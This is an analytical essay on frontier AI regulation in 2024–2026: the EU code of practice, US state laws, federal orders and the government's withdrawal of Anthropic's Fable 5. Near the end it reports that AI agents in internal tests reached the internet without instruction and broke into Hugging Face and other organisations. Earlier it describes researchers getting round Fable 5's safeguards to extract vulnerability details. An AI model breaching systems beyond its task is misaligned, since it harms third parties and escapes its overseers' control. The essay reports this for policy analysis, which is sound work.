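The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair or vice-chair four working groups and write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

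The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third in March 2025. They missed the May deadline, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336.

The code was drafted far more openly than the technical standards were, since anyone could read the drafts. The process was also very fast. Participants had 27 days, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft, which had 21 commitments and dozens of more detailed measures. A large company can assign lawyers to such a task more easily than a charity can.

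Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. This made sense because the providers know how they test models and would have to carry out whatever the experts wrote. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports criticism from Corporate Europe Observatory and a similar group, LobbyControl, which claim that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access, while most other participants had much less opportunity to shape the text.

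### What changed between the drafts

The drafts make it possible to check what happened to particular provisions.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination (December 2024) | Four, without discrimination | Loosened |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only if the provider lacks expertise or can't show that the model adds no new risk (December 2024) | Required, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted older one or the provider can't find an evaluator | Tightened |
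| Unacceptable level of risk | On a scale comparable across companies, where possible (December 2024) | On each company's own scale | Loosened |
| Protection of model weights | At least the third of RAND's five levels (March 2025) | A goal the company sets, which must cover skilled criminals and insiders | Mostly kept |
| Workers who report dangers | A commitment not to retaliate against them (March 2025) | One example of a healthy risk culture | Loosened |

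The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The final text keeps the first four, slightly reworded. Discrimination is now among the examples a company must consider when looking for further risks, but the company decides whether it counts as systemic.

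A legal argument for the change is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. However, according to the second draft, one biased model can pass its bias to many products built on it. The Act's separate rules on hiring software are the obvious alternative, but lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027.

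The code's list of risks to consider also includes sexualised images of real people and images of child abuse. xAI promised to follow this part of the code about five months before users of its chatbot Grok produced such images in large numbers. The promise evidently didn't prevent this. A duty to consider a risk is easy to satisfy, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

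The exemption from outside evaluation, by contrast, became narrower. Under the second draft, a company with its own experts could avoid outside tests by showing that its model added no risk beyond that of other models already on the market. That would have worked much like Meta's framework, in which a new model can look harmless next to a careless rival's. The final text allows a comparison only with a model that the company knows in detail, which in practice means one of its own or one whose weights it has. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

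The first exception has a weakness in that a company can use any model released before July 2025 as its safe reference, even if nobody assessed that model under the code, provided there is no other reason to doubt it. The second exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator, and it requires the company to search early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days. Few organisations can do these evaluations, so companies may sometimes genuinely need this exception.

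The security rules changed less than it seems. The final text no longer names a RAND level, but it requires protection against at least a team of about ten professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's own description of the third level. More importantly, the final text drops the third draft's commitment to reach higher levels as specified. The code covers insiders, including senior researchers. In May 2025, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own security standard covered, so the code requires more of the company on this point than its framework did.

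Some of what the drafters removed had little value. The second draft contained dozens of numerical indicators, including one that a company met if its assessment of its own framework "yield[ed] a positive result". Such an indicator rewards a company for assessing itself leniently. The third draft dropped all the indicators and made the reporting duties more detailed instead.

### Whether American companies weakened the code

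Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works on AI policy at the nonprofit The Future Society, published their accusation on 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text appeared. They wrote that the Commission had met privately with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version only to them. They also thought the Commission had come to judge the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let those companies bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February, before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign.

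The American government also applied pressure through its mission to the EU, which sent a letter of complaint to the Commission and several European governments, according to MLex's *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. In March, according to Fortune (2025), some lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared that the Commission would weaken the rules.

Industry saw the changes differently. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the first draft went beyond the Act and placed a disproportionate burden on American companies. On this view, later changes corrected an overreach. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* also treats the changes as an improvement, describing the final version as closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began", though the company still worried that the code would slow AI development.

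The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement that the chapter's drafters published with the final text. They wrote that they had made difficult trade-offs under legal constraints, and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They had an obvious interest in defending their work, but notes in the second draft support their account of competing demands, at least for outside evaluation. Providers had feared that compulsory tests would become a system of official approval, while others had wanted the tests to be mandatory. The final rule is closer to mandatory testing.

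Nemitz and Oueslati don't name any provision that the companies weakened. Comparing the drafts partly supports their charge, since the protection for workers and the named security levels both disappeared after March. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already found that the third draft was considerably weaker than the first and covered fewer risks, although it welcomed the stricter rule on outside evaluation. So some of the loosening came before the private meetings that Nemitz and Oueslati describe, and at least one important rule became stricter despite the providers' objections. The evidence that companies had better access than everyone else is stronger than the evidence that this access changed particular rules.

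Their most persuasive suggestion was that the Commission could give the code general validity without waiting for any company to sign, which would make it the official test of compliance for everyone. Threatening not to sign would then have given a company very little leverage.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The longest, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose a systemic risk, and its drafters expected only five to 15 companies to need it. The main steps are these:

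1. The company writes a safety framework and approves it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. It lists the systemic risks of the model, starting with the four that the code specifies, and describes how each could lead to harm.
3. It tests the model. The testers must work at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous behaviour, and they need suitable access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators also run tests, with the exceptions already described.
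4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead. It normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.
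7. After release, it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The fourth step gives the company the most freedom. The code requires it to define and justify measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, but doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable. Suppose one company decides that a model is unacceptable if it helps a science graduate make a known virus, while another decides that it is unacceptable only if it helps design a new one. Both could comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons, though the second would release models that the first would hold back.

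The second draft would have narrowed this gap by having companies set their limits on a comparable scale where possible and follow any official guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. A common scale would have been hard to write in 2025, when nobody could measure many of these dangers reliably. But even a rough one would have helped the AI Office notice a company whose limits were much looser than its rivals'.

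The fifth step amounts to a commitment to pause. It covers development as well as release and has no competitor clause. Anthropic had signed the code before it withdrew its own promise to pause in February 2026, and it remained a signatory afterwards, so the withdrawal removed less than it seemed to, at least in Europe. But the step depends on what a company considers acceptable, so a company that loosens its own thresholds also changes when the code would require it to stop.

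The AI Office can at least see a company's reasoning. A company may redact the report it sends to the office only where national security law allows it. The public gets a summary, and only so far as one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office also gets at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only flattering results. Outsiders who relied on the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had no such material to check.

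Gardhouse, Oueslati and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack, while the Act itself contains little on malicious use of AI agents. They also warn that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

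xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects. This was a partial bypass, but xAI accepted the chapter that deals with the gravest dangers.

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports. He also argued that the code could slow AI in Europe and harm European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

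The complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 requires a provider to test its models but doesn't mention outside evaluators, which the Act's introductory text treats as one option where appropriate. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. Signatories do have to work out what words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean throughout the safety chapter. But a company that refuses to sign has to interpret the Act's even more general wording without an agreed text.

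Meta's later conduct suggests another motive, which was to avoid scrutiny that a regulator could enforce. In September 2026 it signed the White House accord, which also provides for an external auditor but not for enforcement by a regulator.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not penalise providers for ignoring them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the requirements. The period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

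The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, giving false information or refusing access to a model. Under the Act, the Commission must consider what the provider promised in the code when it sets the amount, so signing the code may affect the size of a later fine.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This extra time matters less than it might in a slower industry, because frontier developers replace their models quickly.

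The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If following the rules meant a six-week delay that cost more than about a quarter of the company's normal revenue for those weeks, breaking them would save money even if a fine were certain. If the company expected to escape a fine half the time, the threshold would fall to about an eighth of that revenue. The fine alone is therefore a modest deterrent for a developer in a close race. Losing access to the European market would be much worse, since the loss would continue until the company fixed the problem.

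These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also warned that no one was assigned to follow frontier developments, because the existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, as at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from the leading developers although it has no regulation to enforce.

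In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The same article cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office had judged these insufficient.

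### A voluntary text with a statute behind it

That exchange shows the main practical difference between the code and the promises made in Washington and Seoul. When a company gives a journalist or researcher an incomplete answer about a voluntary promise, the matter usually ends there, but the AI Office can ask again and can fine a company that misleads it.

The law also limits what a company can gain by refusing to sign. Meta avoided the code's particular methods but not the Act's duties, whereas a company that stays out of the White House accord has no duties under it. This may be why Mistral signed, even though it had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission declined, and had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework without penalty. Mistral sells mainly in Europe and could not avoid the Act, so the code was probably the easiest way to comply.

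There is less evidence that the code has changed how companies build their models. Most of the large American signatories had safety frameworks before it existed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies already did. For them, the main additions are the duty to use outside evaluators, the deadlines for reporting incidents and the unredacted reports to a regulator. These constrain companies by taking time or reducing secrecy, but none obliges a company to accept a lower level of risk than the one it chose.

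The statute also makes the code harder to weaken than a company's own framework, because no signatory can rewrite it between products. The code is also difficult to tighten, because under the third draft signatories would need to sign any update. The drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but a company that disliked a stricter version could keep to the old one. The AI Office would then have to show that the old measures no longer satisfied the Act.

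## American state laws and federal orders, 2024 to 2026

The European Union backed its voluntary code with a statute, but Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models, so several states wrote their own. California and New York ended up with laws that were less strict than the bills their legislatures had first approved. The federal government opposed most of this state regulation, but in June 2026 it used a letter to force a company to withdraw two models.

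### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a catastrophe. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely and an outside audit every year.

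Wiener softened the bill before the final vote by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when small, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That objection supports covering more models, but the law he signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

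That law, SB 53, grew out of a report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency encouraged Wiener to try again. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires a large developer to:

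- publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only its employees use;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

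An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. They also left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom recommended the law to other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

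### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the original text with language close to SB 53 and removed the ban.

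| Text | Main duties | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care, hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk, and have an annual audit | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
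| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Follow a written safety protocol and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

There is a good argument for making state laws match, since describing the same tests in two formats adds little safety. But New York could have matched California's paperwork without dropping its own ban on dangerous releases. Hochul did keep the shorter reporting deadline, and she added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office has already opened registration.

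Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. No other state requires this. Such audits were among the protections that California had removed twice, first by veto and then by amendment.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that software for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, so the duty of care never took effect. The replacement, due to begin in January 2027, is narrower and relies more on telling people when software has helped make a decision about them. The EU only postponed its own rules on such software.

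### What a fine adds to a company's own promises

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require companies to write a framework covering listed subjects, but each company largely decides what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. The company must then follow the framework it wrote. These requirements are close to the planning duties that Coglianese and Crum recommend, but no regulator has to approve the framework.

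The design improves on a purely voluntary framework. It binds companies that would rather not publish anything, and a company that lies about following its framework can face a penalty. Officials receive reports of incidents that the public might never hear about. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, though this protection would be more useful to the researchers OpenAI dismissed if they could show that it covered their communications.

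SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but if the change is important, the company must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can also keep its ambitious promises in a separate document from its legally binding ones. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. California may never have had the power to enforce that commitment, because the company had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law.

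An early dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a framework that the company writes itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

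No court is publicly known to have imposed a fine under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is small for a large developer. Anthropic's revenue averaged that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, though that penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

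The audits in Illinois may therefore matter more than any of the fines. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test, which its published framework wouldn't show. But an auditor could still pass a company whose own rules were lax, as could the auditors in the White House accord.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Developers and their investors have spent heavily to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the September 2026 White House accord. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections.

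Money on the other side also came largely from the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. The gap was larger in direct federal lobbying, where Meta reported spending about $26 million in 2025 on all issues, not only AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

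These figures don't prove that money changed a particular clause. Newsom and Hochul also had reason to worry about losing employers, and some computer scientists sincerely thought SB 1047 would harm open research. The choice of Bores as a target is stronger evidence of money's influence, because a legislator in another state who sees a bill's sponsor attacked with millions of dollars of advertising may decide to write a milder bill, or none.

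The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, so advocates as well as developers had access to the drafting. People also move between policy work and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the report behind SB 53, has since accepted a job as Anthropic's head of global affairs.

### Attempts to override the states

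Congress can override state laws, a power lawyers call preemption, which could let companies that dislike those laws escape all of them at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update, and urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

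On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order meant to help the United States win the AI race. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes its approach as "preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation". The order directed the Justice Department to form a team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the administration had delayed an earlier draft after members of Congress, including Republicans, opposed it, and that the final order limited which state laws federal legislation should override.

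A president cannot cancel a state law by order, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected states to challenge any concrete step taken under the order. SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. The order may still have discouraged some legislators in other states. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced a bill from six senators to repeal the order.

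The argument for a single national law is reasonable, because a model released in one state is usually available in all of them. But the 2025 attempts were flawed because they would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft Senate negotiators considered in September 2026 would override state AI laws but would also give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That would be much better for the public than the 2025 attempts, provided the government used its power to block models.

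### From a reporting duty to voluntary access

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industries important to national defence. No new statute backed the requirement, so Trump could revoke the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

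By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration also wanted information from AI developers. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which alarmed officials. An early draft of an executive order would have asked developers to share such models with the government up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the administration withdrew the draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

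Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the period to 30 days. It directed officials to design a "voluntary framework" for early access and imposed no licensing or advance approval, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) points out. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

The companies welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right". An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, offers a partial explanation for why they embraced an order that could not compel them: officials had not yet written the framework's terms, so companies that cooperated early could hope to influence them. It adds that the industry's real legal fear was that voluntary review would turn into mandatory licensing.

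Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would immediately have blocked any attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department kept a model off the market by other means.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

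Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees.

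The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

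Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software faced sudden interruptions. The law firm advised them to find every program, including automatic ones, that might send the model a request.

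The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said that before the launch it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and others, and that nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

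Anthropic's later tests support its view of the flaw. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

The company spent the next two weeks working with officials and trained a new classifier to block the method in the Amazon report. The classifier stopped more than 99% of attempts but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

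The ban was one of the strongest constraints any government had placed on a frontier model, in that it made the developer give up something it would have kept. It probably did much less for safety. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The letter's terms would also have barred a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal, although nationality has little to do with who might misuse a model.

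Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious flaws, and computing power for the government's own tests. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. If the government had agreed to such a scale before June, both sides would at least have had a shared standard to use in arguing about the Amazon report.

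### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a political risk firm, OpenAI did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

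Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to licensing. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also describes the result as "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

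The evidence for this comes from two companies over a few weeks, and outsiders don't know what the government would do to a developer that declined to give it early access. Still, the largest developers now have good reason to act as if they needed permission. In some respects their position is worse than under a real licence, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

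The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) observes that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule against sharing could remove one of the few capable outside testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

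Officials have a reason to keep some of this secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train its model to pass or show attackers what to try. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise: the tests stay classified, but the government publishes the level of computing power or capability at which it will review a model. Developers would then at least know in advance whether to expect a review.

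The legal basis for the June letter is also doubtful. Export controls apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner. Users of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but never the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the theory that each answer could count as technology, but objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government lifted them within three weeks, before any court had settled the question.

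The decision received little review inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Five Democratic senators wrote a letter complaining about "opaque" standards (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

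The lack of review is especially troubling because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk in February for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Officials may have acted in June only out of concern about hacking, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria or a written explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was made for safety or as retaliation. Conner adds that a president could use the same power to give one political party early access to a model before an election, or to hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in.

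Giving officials discretion also works poorly against racing between AI developers, because a developer that can't tell why it was penalized has more reason to stay friendly with officials than to improve its tests.

Discretion lets governments act quickly. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after release, while the EU took more than five years from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. That speed might have mattered a great deal if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

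### Bills for mandatory testing

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed such a statute in July 2026. He compared testing models before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars, and did not want to rely on the "goodwill of some of these tech CEOs", according to his office (2026). His Secure AI Development Act would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The law firm King & Spalding writes that this would be part of the first federal mandate for access before release.

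The bill defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform if modified, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since a small but dangerous model would count. The definition is also harder to apply, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after testing it. Giving the agency a copy of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

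A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the minimum fine would be roughly 0.1% of that. A regulator would have to impose far more than the minimum to make a large company wait.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a milder bill the same month. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Conner wants Congress to go further and let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. That would keep most of the speed of the June letter while making the power much harder to abuse.

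The Senate made little progress. On 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed their accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. That day Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wants federal rules to replace the state laws, objected.

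## The agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of the safeguards

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet during internal tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. No employee had told the agents to do this. Many safeguards take effect only when a company releases a model, so the break-ins are a good test of which ones apply earlier.

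### What the companies disclosed

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents looked elsewhere for the answers and, starting on 10 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

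Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company admitted its part two days later. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and later added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other online services.

The admission led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the models included Mythos 5 and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. So Anthropic's agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break through a barrier to get online. The incidents took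 place between April and July, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

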